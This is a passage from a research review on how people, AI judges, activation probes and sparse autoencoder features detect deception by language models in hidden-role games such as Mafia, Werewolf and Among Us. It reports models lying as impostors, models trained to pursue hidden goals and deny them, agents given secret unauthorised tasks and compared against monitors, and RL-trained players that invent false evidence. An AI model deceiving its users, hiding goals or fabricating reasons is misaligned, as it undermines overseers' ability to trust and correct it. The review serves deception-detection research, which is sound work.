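| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Kao and colleagues' judge did better with the AI games on the fourth day, although they describe the result as consistent across days. Most of the overall gap comes from the first day, when the judge scored below chance on the AI games. From the second day on, it found at least one mafioso in 62% of AI transcripts and 64% of human ones.

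Differences in transcript length also complicate the comparison. The average AI game contained about 269 messages of 110 words each, or roughly 29,500 words, while the average human game contained about 430 words. Kao and colleagues rejected the idea that so much text overwhelmed the judge, because its accuracy rose as the days went on and the transcripts grew longer. But each new day also adds a vote and a killing, which are useful evidence. The judge could benefit from this evidence and still be hampered by thousands of words of repetitive talk. Running AI games with a strict limit on message length would be a better test.

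The judge's score also depends on the bystanders, because the judge has to tell the mafiosi apart from them. A bystander who behaves oddly makes the mafiosi safer without any effort on their part. In one AI game, the judge accused a bystander called Ronny partly because he had hinted that others were steering the conversation. Kao and colleagues saw this as a sign that the AI mafiosi had imitated bystanders well. It could equally mean that Ronny, who was played by the same model, talked like a mafioso.

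The two studies suggest that the choice of judge matters at least as much as whether the deceiver is human or AI. On human games from the same collection, with the first day excluded, GPT-4 found at least one mafioso in 81% of Yoo and Kim's transcripts, and GPT-4-Turbo did so in 64% of the transcripts used by Kao and colleagues. The prompts and the selection of games differed, and the samples are small, but this 17-point gap is more than twice as large as the gap between human and AI deceivers.

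### Verbal cues in AI Werewolf

If AI deceivers have verbal habits that give them away, a judge might need only a sentence or two to detect them. Cui and colleagues looked for such habits by comparing 1,394 speeches by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, all played by AI models speaking Chinese. They left out the special roles because a seer, for instance, has different things to talk about. They counted words from 12 categories, adjusting for the length of each speech and the model that produced it.

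Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and also more expressing uncertainty, but only by about 0.07 words per 100, and no speech could be longer than 240 characters. Werewolves also appeared to use more emotional language, but the difference disappeared without the word *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". They used fewer aggressive words than the villagers.

Whole speeches were more informative than word counts. Three people familiar with Werewolf rated 392 speeches without knowing the speakers' roles. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated werewolves 0.42 points higher than other players for defending themselves at excessive length and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable. The raters did not guess who was a werewolf, so their accuracy cannot be compared with that of the AI judges.

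Each AI judge saw two labelled speeches by werewolves and two by villagers, taken from other games by the same model, and then had to guess whether a new speech was by a werewolf or a villager. On 480 speeches, half of them by werewolves, accuracy ranged from 60.8% for GPT-oss to 70.2% for GLM. That is higher than people's usual 54%, but the people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis had no labelled examples, and they were judging whether a statement was a lie, whereas a werewolf's speech may be entirely true.

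A further test shows that a classifier can easily succeed without detecting deception. Cui and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to separate the werewolf side from ordinary villagers, which it did with 88% accuracy. The same kind of classifier separated ordinary villagers from special roles on the villagers' side with 90% accuracy. Villagers and these special roles are both honest, so this second classifier must have been recognising what players in each role talk about.

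Cui and colleagues also asked six models to write speeches for the same moments in a game, sometimes as a villager and sometimes as a werewolf instructed to speak like a villager. The werewolves' speeches contained 0.16 more words of certainty per 100 words, so the models did not quite match Braverman and colleagues' ideal mafioso, who imitates a bystander perfectly. But the prompts differed in both the player's identity and the instruction about how to speak, and either could have caused the difference.

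Verbal cues to deception may not carry over from one setting to another. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested models on arguments that counted as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim, whether or not it was true. Models that had done well on other datasets scored close to chance on this one. Language models tended to treat factual accuracy as a sign of sincerity, so they judged most of the arguments honest. When asked to reason step by step, they became too suspicious instead. A mafioso who deceives using only true remarks would be hard to detect for the same reason.

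### People questioning AI deceivers

In Candussio and colleagues' game, a player reads a short case file and asks two chatbots up to four questions each. In one case, one of a science festival's two chatbots has sent an offensive message from the festival's email account. The program instructs the innocent chatbot to answer truthfully and allows the guilty one to deceive. Neither receives the other's answers. No single question can expose the guilty chatbot, because it may also tell the truth.

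Over three days, visitors completed 415 games in Italian and chose the guilty chatbot in 56.6% of them. If the games were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, so people probably did slightly better than chance. They asked only about four or five of a possible eight questions.

The answers contained more evidence than the players used. Deceptive chatbots tended to be less helpful, give shorter answers and hedge more, and a simple rule based on these differences gave the correct choice 75.6% of the time. The rule might not work elsewhere, since an honest chatbot can be brief and cautious too.

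These people did almost exactly as well as one would predict from experiments with human liars. Bond and DePaulo also expressed accuracy as *d*′, the distance between the average apparent honesty of truths and of lies, measured in standard deviations. They found an average of 0.24. If the apparent honesty of truths and of lies follows two bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For *d*′ = 0.24, the AUROC is 0.567. In a choice between one deceptive and one honest speaker, the AUROC is also the expected share of correct choices, so people should choose correctly 56.7% of the time. Players of RogueAI scored 56.6%. Such a close match is partly luck, because an interrogation and a one-minute recording are very different tasks. But it gives no reason to think that people find AI liars much harder to catch than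 human ones, or much easier.

There is less evidence from full hidden-role games. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) recruited 160 people to play with AI agents. In 100 of the games, one person played on the villagers' side and the other six players were AI. The person and several AI players were trying to identify the same AI werewolves, so comparing their votes would be very informative. However, according to Kao and colleagues, the study compared win rates, and one person's contribution to a win is hard to separate from that of AI teammates. Nobody appears to have published results from human players of O'Gara's Hoodwinked.

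### Spotting an AI and spotting a lie

In games that mix people and AI, a person may identify an AI player without noticing a lie. Everyone who played Werewolf against language models for *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024) said the AI players were easy to recognise, because they kept urging others to provide more information and did not analyse the game. This would help a person find the werewolves if they knew that the werewolves were AI, but not if the villagers were AI too.

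In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) directly studied how well students recognize AI players. In their game, three middle-school students chat anonymously with three AI doubles, each of which pretends to be one of the students, and vote on whom to remove. On the first day, 79.3% of the students' votes went to an AI. On the second day, after the researchers had given the doubles more personal information, 86.7% did. The improvement is only weak evidence of learning (*p* = 0.10).

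At the start of this game, a student choosing at random among the five other players would vote for an AI 60% of the time. Each student could also easily recognise the AI double claiming to be him or her. To find the others, students looked for signs of a machine. One asked what colour the wall was, which anyone in the room could see. Others noticed that the AI players repeated themselves or used outdated slang. But they also voted out classmates whose spelling and grammar were too good, and one student admitted to removing a human who "was talking like an AI".

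Every double in this game was lying about who it was, so identifying the AI also identified the liar. But the wall question would be useless in a game of Mafia between ten language models, or against a chatbot that openly says it is an AI and lies about something else. Recognising an AI is not always easy either. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adults exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time, and AI systems passed the test.

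Schumacher and colleagues also asked three fairly small language models to judge from transcripts of the students' games whether each player was human. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Answering "human" every time would have scored 0.65, so the models showed little skill. Schumacher and colleagues compare these scores with the students' 86.7%, but that figure is the share of correct votes, not an F1 score. A fairer comparison is with two of the researchers, who also worked from transcripts and were about 92% accurate. People were clearly better than these models at recognising AI players, but these results don't show whether they would also be better at catching AI players in a lie.

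### Giving both judges the same AI games

No published study appears to have asked both people and AI judges to find the deceivers in the same games played by AI. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could collect Mafia games, some played by people and some by AI, under the same rules and message length limit, and remove names and revealed roles from the transcripts. People and AI judges would then read the same transcripts with the same instructions and give every player a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Calculating the AUROC for each combination of judge and liar would give comparable figures for the table's four cells.

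Some of the human judges should be experienced players, and all should have enough time and a reward for accuracy. Otherwise the experiment might only show that people paid a small fee skim long transcripts. Limiting the length of the transcripts would also help, since few people will read 29,500 words carefully.

The researchers would also need games in which AI mafiosi play among human bystanders, and games in which human mafiosi play among AI bystanders. These would show whether a judge's low score is due to skilful mafiosi or to suspicious-looking bystanders. But in these mixed games a judge could succeed just by noticing who writes like a machine, so the researchers would need to have all the messages rewritten in one style, which might remove real signs of deception.

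The main difficulty would be sample size. A study would need about 960 independent games with human deceivers and 960 with AI deceivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Kao and colleagues found between the two. They had 28 and 35. Comparing two judges takes fewer games because both read the same ones.

### People advised by an AI detector

In practice, a person may make the final decision after seeing an AI's opinion. Loconte and colleagues tested this arrangement by having 373 people judge written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, half of which contained lies. A slider showed an AI's supposed rating of each account, from −50 (certainly deceptive) to +50 (certainly truthful), and participants gave their own rating on the same scale.

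The researchers generated the advice instead of using a real AI, and made it right either 89% or 54% of the time. People who received the accurate advice reached an AUROC of 0.76, well below the 0.90 the advice would have scored alone. People who received the poor advice reached 0.57, which was not significantly better than the advice alone (0.54).

Good advice therefore seems to have helped people a great deal, though there was no group without advice to confirm this. But people's corrections made the accurate detector's judgements less accurate. They objected mainly to its accusations, which they moved an average of 17 points towards "truthful", while moving its "truthful" judgements an average of only 3 points towards "deceptive".

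Loconte and colleagues also found that people departed further from accusations as the AI became more confident, which they interpret as resistance to confident accusations. A simpler possible explanation is that people generally tend to believe others and pay too little attention to the advice, which could produce much the same pattern without any particular dislike of confidence. For example, someone who ignored the AI and always set the slider at +20 would be 25 points away from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 65 points away from a confident one at −45. For favourable judgements at +5 and +45, the distances would be only 15 and 25 points.

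The researchers assigned the invented detector's confidence at random in this experiment, so its very confident judgements were no more likely to be right than its less confident ones. A real detector's confidence usually carries some information, and people might learn to use it if they found out after each case whether the detector had been right. The invented detector's mistakes were also random, whereas a real one might make mistakes that a person could recognise and correct.

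Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which an algorithm was 69% accurate by itself, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgements. In another experiment, by von Schenk and colleagues, people who chose to see an algorithm's prediction were more likely to act on its accusations than people who were shown it automatically.

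All of these experiments used human liars. For AI deceivers, the available advice would be less reliable than that of the 89%-accurate detector Loconte and colleagues invented. The five AI judges in Cui and colleagues' Werewolf study were 61% to 70% accurate, closer to the 54% detector, whose advice left people little better than chance.

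## Reading a deceiver's internal activations

The AI judges in Cui and colleagues' Werewolf study had access only to the words of a speech. A probe uses a model's activations instead, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report AUROCs above 0.95 for probes on their Among Us games. But the scores vary with how much of the game's text is in the model's context, and some may reflect detection of the impostor role rather than deception.

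### From honest and dishonest prompts to game play

Phi-4, the model they probed, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 5,120 numbers at each of its 40 layers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained their main probe on RepEng, a published set of paired texts in which one prompt calls for honesty and the other for dishonesty. They ran each text through Phi-4, recorded the activations after layer 20 for the last ten tokens, and labelled them honest or dishonest. Logistic regression then found a weight for each of the 5,120 numbers. For a list of activations *x*, the probe's output is

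*P*(dishonest) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))),

where *w*·*x* is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until dishonest examples score high and honest ones score low. Phi-4 itself does not change.

To test the probe, the researchers ran text from the games through Phi-4 and calculated the same score with the weights fixed. The probe's training data contained no Among Us text, so it could not have learned the habits of impostors in this game. GPT-4o-mini rated each turn for lying and for deception, and these ratings served as the correct answers.

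### What the model had read

The table shows the probe's AUROC for deception as the researchers gave Phi-4 more of the text. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Text given to Phi-4 | All actions | Speech only |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Plus the player's private reasoning | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Plus the prompt describing the state of the game | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Plus the system prompt, which states the player's role | 1.00 | 1.00 |

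About 77% of the actions involve no speech, and most of these reveal little about the player's role. An impostor and a crewmate who walk from Electrical to Storage produce the same line of text. A kill or a trip through a vent does identify an impostor, but a probe trained on honest and dishonest prompts has not been trained to recognize this.

With the private reasoning, the score rises to 0.95, but the impostor often states its deception openly there, so anyone who could read the reasoning would hardly need a probe. In the turn described earlier, for example, the impostor writes that it will use a wiring task as an alibi.

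The 0.98 for speech alone is more surprising. If the two sides' scores follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 94% on an equal mix of deceptive and honest statements, far above what Cui and colleagues' judges achieved on single speeches. Yet Phi-4 had no more information in this test than an outside judge, because it had neither the speaker's role nor its reasoning. In many cases the speaker was Llama 3.3 70B, the other model in these games. The information the probe used must therefore have been present in the words. Running an ordinary text classifier on the same statements would show whether the activations added anything, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did not report this comparison.

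### Recognising the impostor

The perfect score with the system prompt might come from the word "impostor" itself. That prompt tells the player "You are an Impostor" and lists the impostors' names. Because "impostor" is also an ordinary word for somebody who deceives, a probe trained on prompts about pretending to be dishonest could respond to the word alone. It would then give every impostor a high score, even one who was telling the truth.

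The labels cannot show whether the probes detect deception or only a player's role, because GPT-4o-mini knew each player's role when it rated the turns, and its deception labels matched the roles almost perfectly. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might work for "uninteresting reasons" such as detecting the words for the roles. In response, they kept the prompts to little more than the rules of the game, though the prompts still include the player's role. They also published the probe's score for every token, which shows that the probe responds to deceptive plans but also to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

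Their separate results for lying look like better evidence, because impostors sometimes tell the truth. The RepEng probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying, and a probe trained on the games themselves reached 0.86. But a detector that recognised only the role would also score well. Suppose that all seven players take two turns each, crewmates never lie, and impostors lie half the time. There are then two lies and twelve honest turns, ten of them by crewmates. A pure role detector ranks each lie above the ten crewmate turns and level with the two honest impostor turns, so its AUROC is

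10/12 + ½ × 2/12 ≈ 0.92.

The speech-only result is harder to explain this way, since Phi-4 was not told the role. Even there, the two sides may talk about different things. Cui and colleagues call this a role-topic confound, and their classifier for telling ordinary villagers from honest special roles shows how strong it can be. But a probe trained on RepEng had no opportunity to learn what crewmates usually talk about. A reasonable explanation is that what the probe learned about dishonesty partly overlaps with real deceptive speech, but the experiment does not establish this.

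Giving the roles neutral names, such as "role A" and "role B", would be an easy test. A stronger test would compare true and false statements by players with the same role.

### Separating the role from the lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues built training data that make this comparison possible. They used Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's program to generate games of Among Us and Werewolf, then sorted statements by the speaker's side and by whether the statement was knowingly false. Their Among Us data contain 1,616 true and 1,616 false statements by impostors, and the same numbers by crewmates. A detector that used only the speaker's role would score 0.5 on this set.

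Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced crewmate lies by replaying situations with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood. In one example, a crewmate who has seen nothing suspicious claims to have watched another player use a vent. Most of the impostors' true statements in Among Us also came from replays, with an instruction to be truthful or to confess.

Replayed statements might differ in style from spontaneous ones, which would give a probe another shortcut. This shortcut would help little in the Among Us data, where half of the falsehoods and 40% of the truths are replays. In the Werewolf data, half of the falsehoods but none of the truths are replays, so a probe that could recognise replays but not lies would reach an AUROC of 0.75.

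The labels also leave out deception that involves no false statement. In another example, an impostor plans to make "a concise and misleading statement" and then proposes that everyone discuss which tasks they have completed. The data correctly list this as containing no falsehood, but the player is plainly trying to mislead. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would miss impostors who deceive with true remarks or harmless suggestions.

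The two hidden-role games make up only about 8% of the 163,016 transcripts in the full dataset. The rest involve anything from fabricated statistics to false reports of what a software tool returned.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is to detect. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second network that learns without such labels to break activations into recurring parts. It approximates a list of activations *x* as

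*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a fixed direction, or feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training forces nearly all the *f* values to be zero for any one token. Another language model then writes a short label for each feature after examining the passages in which it is most active.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso picked features that responded differently to honest and dishonest prompts and tested them on impostors and crewmates. A feature labelled as the assistant promoting and embodying honesty had an AUROC of 0.967, and one labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" had 0.851. The other eight in their table did worse. Three honesty features and one about encouraging honesty when users ask for help with deception scored exactly 0.500, as a feature that was never active would. A feature for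 contexts involving deception or lying scored 0.182, so it was usually more active for crewmates. Because the test compared roles, the two successful features are open to the same doubt as the probes.

If a feature controlled dishonesty, changing it should change how much a model lies. The researchers tested this by steering Llama 3.3 70B, which means strengthening or weakening its features as it played. Small changes didn't affect how the impostors played, and large ones made the text incoherent. In one example, an impostor steered towards honesty says that "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" and that it has not played any part in the game yet. The feature affected how much the model talked about honesty but did not make it admit to anything.

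### Features that stayed silent during lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about detection. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model receives an invented record of five rounds rather than playing a whole game. It is told that it is the Fascist Leader and must give a speech after other players have demanded to know its party. Lying is officially illegal, but nobody enforces the law.

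All 38 models lied at least once. This is weak evidence about any single model, because some had as few as two trials and the prompt opens with "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN". But it does give the researchers clear lies to examine, because what the models said contradicts the truth given in the prompt.

In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of these lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues then steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game about snails and slugs to avoid political associations, but the model kept claiming to be a snail. The steering tool worked, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

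There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Strengthening a feature labeled as linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. These cases suggest that a feature's label can be a poor guide to what it does.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for features by searching feature labels for words like "deception", while Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose features by how they responded to examples. Most of the features chosen by response still failed. Neither study managed to stop lies by steering, but these results are not fully independent because both studies used tools from the company Goodfire on the same model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able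 to detect deception did not make it possible to control it.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with a stock-trading scenario, where they ignored the feature labels and looked at patterns across all the features. These patterns separated responses that made an illegal trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places a trade contains more of this material than a refusal, so the patterns may reflect the subject of the text, much as a probe in Among Us may reflect the player's role.

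### Probes on other kinds of lie

A probe can perform almost perfectly on data like its training set and worse than chance on other data. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), one reason is that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, many different directions separate the examples equally well, and only some have to do with lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this in Phi-4, where probes trained on subsets of the same dataset pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

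Their probes for dishonesty also failed on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. They argue that a model made to begin a false answer is not trying to deceive. For instance, when given the start of the claim that crossed eyes will get stuck, Phi-4 continued that they would get "tired and sore". This fits the idea that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But if they do, TruthfulQA and Among Us should have little in common, so it is puzzling that probes trained on TruthfulQA did well on Among Us.

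Broader tests have produced mixed results. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors that worked on one type of lie often failed on another, especially when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie. On one set, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself worked.

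*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared models prompted to lie with models that had learned to lie through further training. One trained model believes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form *allée* when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The two kinds of probe tested had median AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.87 on prompted lies, but both fell to 0.75 on the trained liars.

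The cut-off for calling something a lie transferred even less well. Cooney and colleagues set it so that a probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers. With that cut-off, one probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52 on the trained liars, barely above chance, though its ranking of answers still contained useful information. They also found a calibration error in an earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73%. An AUROC near 1 in a game therefore gives little assurance that a fixed cut-off will work elsewhere.

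Impostors in Among Us resemble the prompted liars, since their instructions give them a reason to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tested eight earlier probes on characters whose statements contradict the facts, stresses that probes depend heavily on whether their training data separate lying from whatever accompanies it. One response is to train probes for particular kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used separate prompts for 16 types, from white lies to forgery, with seven further prompt pairs as non-deceptive controls.

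Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained single probes on many kinds of falsehood, and did much better than Cooney and colleagues on largely the same kind of trained liars. Their most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 across eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues' work. But a simpler method that used no probe did equally well. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies.

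One model in this test had learned to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe detected these denials almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally but gave the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe's reading was correct for the character but did not reveal the model's goal. For the same reason, a probe that detects deception when a model plays an impostor may find none when the model plays another character.

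The strongest results came from tests in which AI agents received a secret, unauthorised task alongside their ordinary work. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The difference was larger when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. At that rate, the share of one agent's steps flagged after it began the secret task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for a leading monitor. These agents were also following instructions, so their deception is closer to an impostor's assigned lies than to deception a model chooses for itself, which Smith and colleagues consider much harder to label.

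### Access to the model

Unlike a fellow player or an outside judge, a probe needs access to the deceiver's weights, or at least to a system that records its activations as it runs. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can get it for an open-weight model.

Each model also needs its own probe, because the same activation can mean different things in different models. Cooney and colleagues retrained their detectors even for versions of one model that had learned different secrets. After an agent acted, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They then supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves and compared the probe's scores for the two. A player in Among Us can question a suspect but cannot supply the suspect's answer and measure how the suspect's model processes it.

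However, the probe takes little compute to run because the model computes its activations anyway. A separate AI monitor has to process the whole transcript again.

Someone without access to the deceiver could run its words through an open model and apply a probe to that model's activations instead. The speech-only test in Among Us did this whenever Phi-4 processed a statement by Llama. This method can work if the wording reveals that the speaker is deceiving. It would fail on Hollinsworth and colleagues' pair of models with identical denials, because the open model would compute the same activations for both.

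## Prompting and training models to detect better

Researchers have also tried to improve detectors that cannot read a deceiver's activations and must rely on what it says and does. Early work changed how the detector reasons before it speaks or votes, and later work trained it. Win rates have risen in several games, but a side can win more often by tracking votes or coordinating better, without detecting more lies. A model may also learn habits that help only in the games it practised.

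### Recursive contemplation

*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompting method for Avalon called recursive contemplation. Before speaking, the model guesses every other player's role from the game so far, thinks about the situation and drafts a statement. It then imagines how each role, good or evil, would react to the draft, and revises both its thoughts and the statement. The other players see only the final statement.

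Guessing the other players' roles is the part of recursive contemplation that concerns detection. In one example, a deceiver argues that replacing a good player with an evil one would balance the team and help to expose the evil side. A model that only reasoned step by step accepted this argument, while one using recursive contemplation recognized the trick. Imagining how other players will react helps more with concealment, for instance by stopping Merlin from announcing that he is Merlin. A higher win rate for the good side could therefore come from better detection or better concealment.

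When both sides reasoned step by step, the good side won 15.0% of games and the evil side 85.0%. When both used recursive contemplation, Wang and colleagues report 19.4% and 70.6%. The last two figures add up to 90% instead of 100%, perhaps because they come from different sets of games. The good side's win rate seems to have risen by somewhere between 4 and 14 percentage points.

### Leaving the inference to a probabilistic model

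Language models can be surprisingly poor at the logic of Avalon. Suppose two of five players are deceivers. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one of the two deceivers, so the fifth player, Eve, must be honest. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, found that two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this.

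Their system, GRAIL, gives the inference to a probabilistic model and leaves the talking to a language model. It plays only on the good side, in a six-player Avalon without Merlin or other special roles. A neural network estimates how likely each player is to be a deceiver from the teams, votes and mission results. The researchers trained this network on more than 100,000 online games with the chat left out. GRAIL then combines the estimates:

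*P*(*r*₁, …, *r*₆) ∝ *C*(*r*₁, …, *r*₆) · ∏ *F*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ) · *p*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ),

where *r*ⱼ is 1 if player *j* is a deceiver and 0 if not, *C* is 1 if there are exactly two deceivers and 0 otherwise, *F*ⱼ is the network's estimate, and *p*ⱼ comes from the language model. GRAIL looks for the most probable assignment of roles and approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil.

The language model reads the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same, a deliberately crude signal that sets *p*ⱼ(1) to 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, respectively. With β = 0.1, "rise" multiplies the probability of assignments in which that player is a deceiver by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, relative to the other assignments. β starts near zero and grows as the game goes on.

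Teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of their games against four kinds of AI deceivers. Teams using recursive contemplation with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, won 43%. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, three fewer games out of 80 than GRAIL, but generated more than ten times as much text.

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL in games with people. Two human deceivers played against a good side of three AI agents and one human, and nobody knew that AI was playing. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with OpenAI's o4-mini (*p* = 0.054). The human players were novices, and the study had no games with an all-human good side for comparison. Votes on proposed teams are more direct evidence of detection than wins, since approving a team amounts to predicting that it contains no deceiver. GRAIL's votes were more accurate than those of its human teammates (*p* = 0.007).

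### Avalon without conversation

GRAIL did not need the chat to win. It still won 75% of games against AI deceivers with the language model's judgements switched off, even when the small Llama 3.1 8B wrote its messages. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced an older program, DeepRole, which learned five-player Avalon by playing against itself and neither read nor sent messages.

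DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways of assigning the roles. If ρ is one such assignment and *h* is the public record of teams, votes and missions, then

*P*(ρ | *h*) ∝ *P*(ρ) · *C*(ρ, *h*) · ∏ πᵢ(*h* | ρ),

where *C* is 0 if the record rules the assignment out and 1 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that player *i* would have acted as it did if ρ were true. DeepRole obtains πᵢ from its own strategy, so in effect it asks what it would have done in each player's place.

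On a popular Avalon website, DeepRole won 60.0% of 80 games with four people, while a human in its place won 48.1%. The gap is about two standard errors. On the good side, DeepRole won 51% of its games and a human won 40%, but DeepRole played only 37 games on that side, so its advantage at detecting deception in games with people is less certain.

These results suggest that a player can do well in Avalon with little or no ability to detect lies in speech. DeepRole still has to deal with deceptive actions, such as a spy who lets a mission succeed to look trustworthy. But chat did help GRAIL, which became confident about who the deceivers were by the third round with it and by the fourth or fifth without it. The chat made a larger difference against people than against AI. Because a win rate in Avalon reflects evidence from both actions and chat, researchers who want to measure lie detection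 need to report how well the same detector does without the chat.

### Rewards for listening and speaking

A training signal can target detection more precisely than a win rate does. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to play a crewmate in a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. After every message in a meeting, the program queries each living crewmate on whom it would vote for and records the probabilities.

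To improve listening, training gives a crewmate a penalty of −log π(*q*), where π(*q*) is the probability it assigns to the true impostor. The penalty is 1.39 if that probability is 25% and 0.22 if it is 80%. To improve speaking, training rewards a crewmate by the change in *B* after its message, where *B* is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If three crewmates move from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, *B* rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the speaker's reward is 0.5. Mirakhor's deceptive efficacy also measures changes in suspicion, but over a whole meeting, which makes it harder to attribute a change to any one speaker.

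Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's rewards for winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal, and the speaking reward added little. Without the listening signal, even a model that had already learned to identify impostors soon lost that ability and voted at random. Winning is a poor training signal for voting because a crewmate can lose after voting correctly or win after voting wrongly.

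Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors against these crewmates, and crewmates against the new impostors, for several rounds. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, so their skill did not depend on a naive opponent. The impostors learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and to accuse others in return, which sometimes fooled crewmates who had not seen the murder.

Some tactics the crewmates learned had nothing to do with detection. In early experiments, they all stayed silent in meetings and voted out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This won nearly every game until the impostor adapted. The researchers prevented this tactic by keeping one crewmate's strategy fixed. Even in the final version, crewmates often invented evidence against the real impostor, because the speaking reward depends on whether listeners reach the right conclusion, whether or not the argument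 is true. An AI overseer trained this way might identify the right culprit but give people false reasons.

### Can a model learn from winning alone?

Two papers from late 2026 reach different conclusions. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model only when its side won. Its win rate in Werewolf climbed to 88% during training and then fell to 38%, while in Avalon it rose from 23% to 39%. They had more success when they rewarded the model for identifying roles from a transcript. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. The gains were largest late in the game, when there was more evidence to combine. Training raised the model's score for identifying the wolves from 0.42 to 0.53 after one day of in-game discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 after three.

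He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, did get good results from training on wins and losses. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model played one seat beside fixed copies of itself, against the larger Gemma-3-27B. It played each starting position eight times, and each result was scored relative to the other seven. If the model won six of the eight, each win counted for +0.58 and each loss for −1.73, so it learned more from losing an easy position than from winning one. Comparing games from the same starting position removes some of the luck of the deal. Together with the imitation stage, this may explain why their training was steadier than Zhang and colleagues'.

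The model practised Werewolf and two word games, Undercover and Insider, and its win rate in these rose from 33% to 81%. Its win rate also rose from 39% to 54% across Resistance, Spyfall and Chameleon, which it had never practised. Resistance is Avalon without the special roles. In Spyfall and Chameleon, everyone except the hidden player knows a secret location or word, so the others have to notice who doesn't know it.

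### How much of the gain was detection

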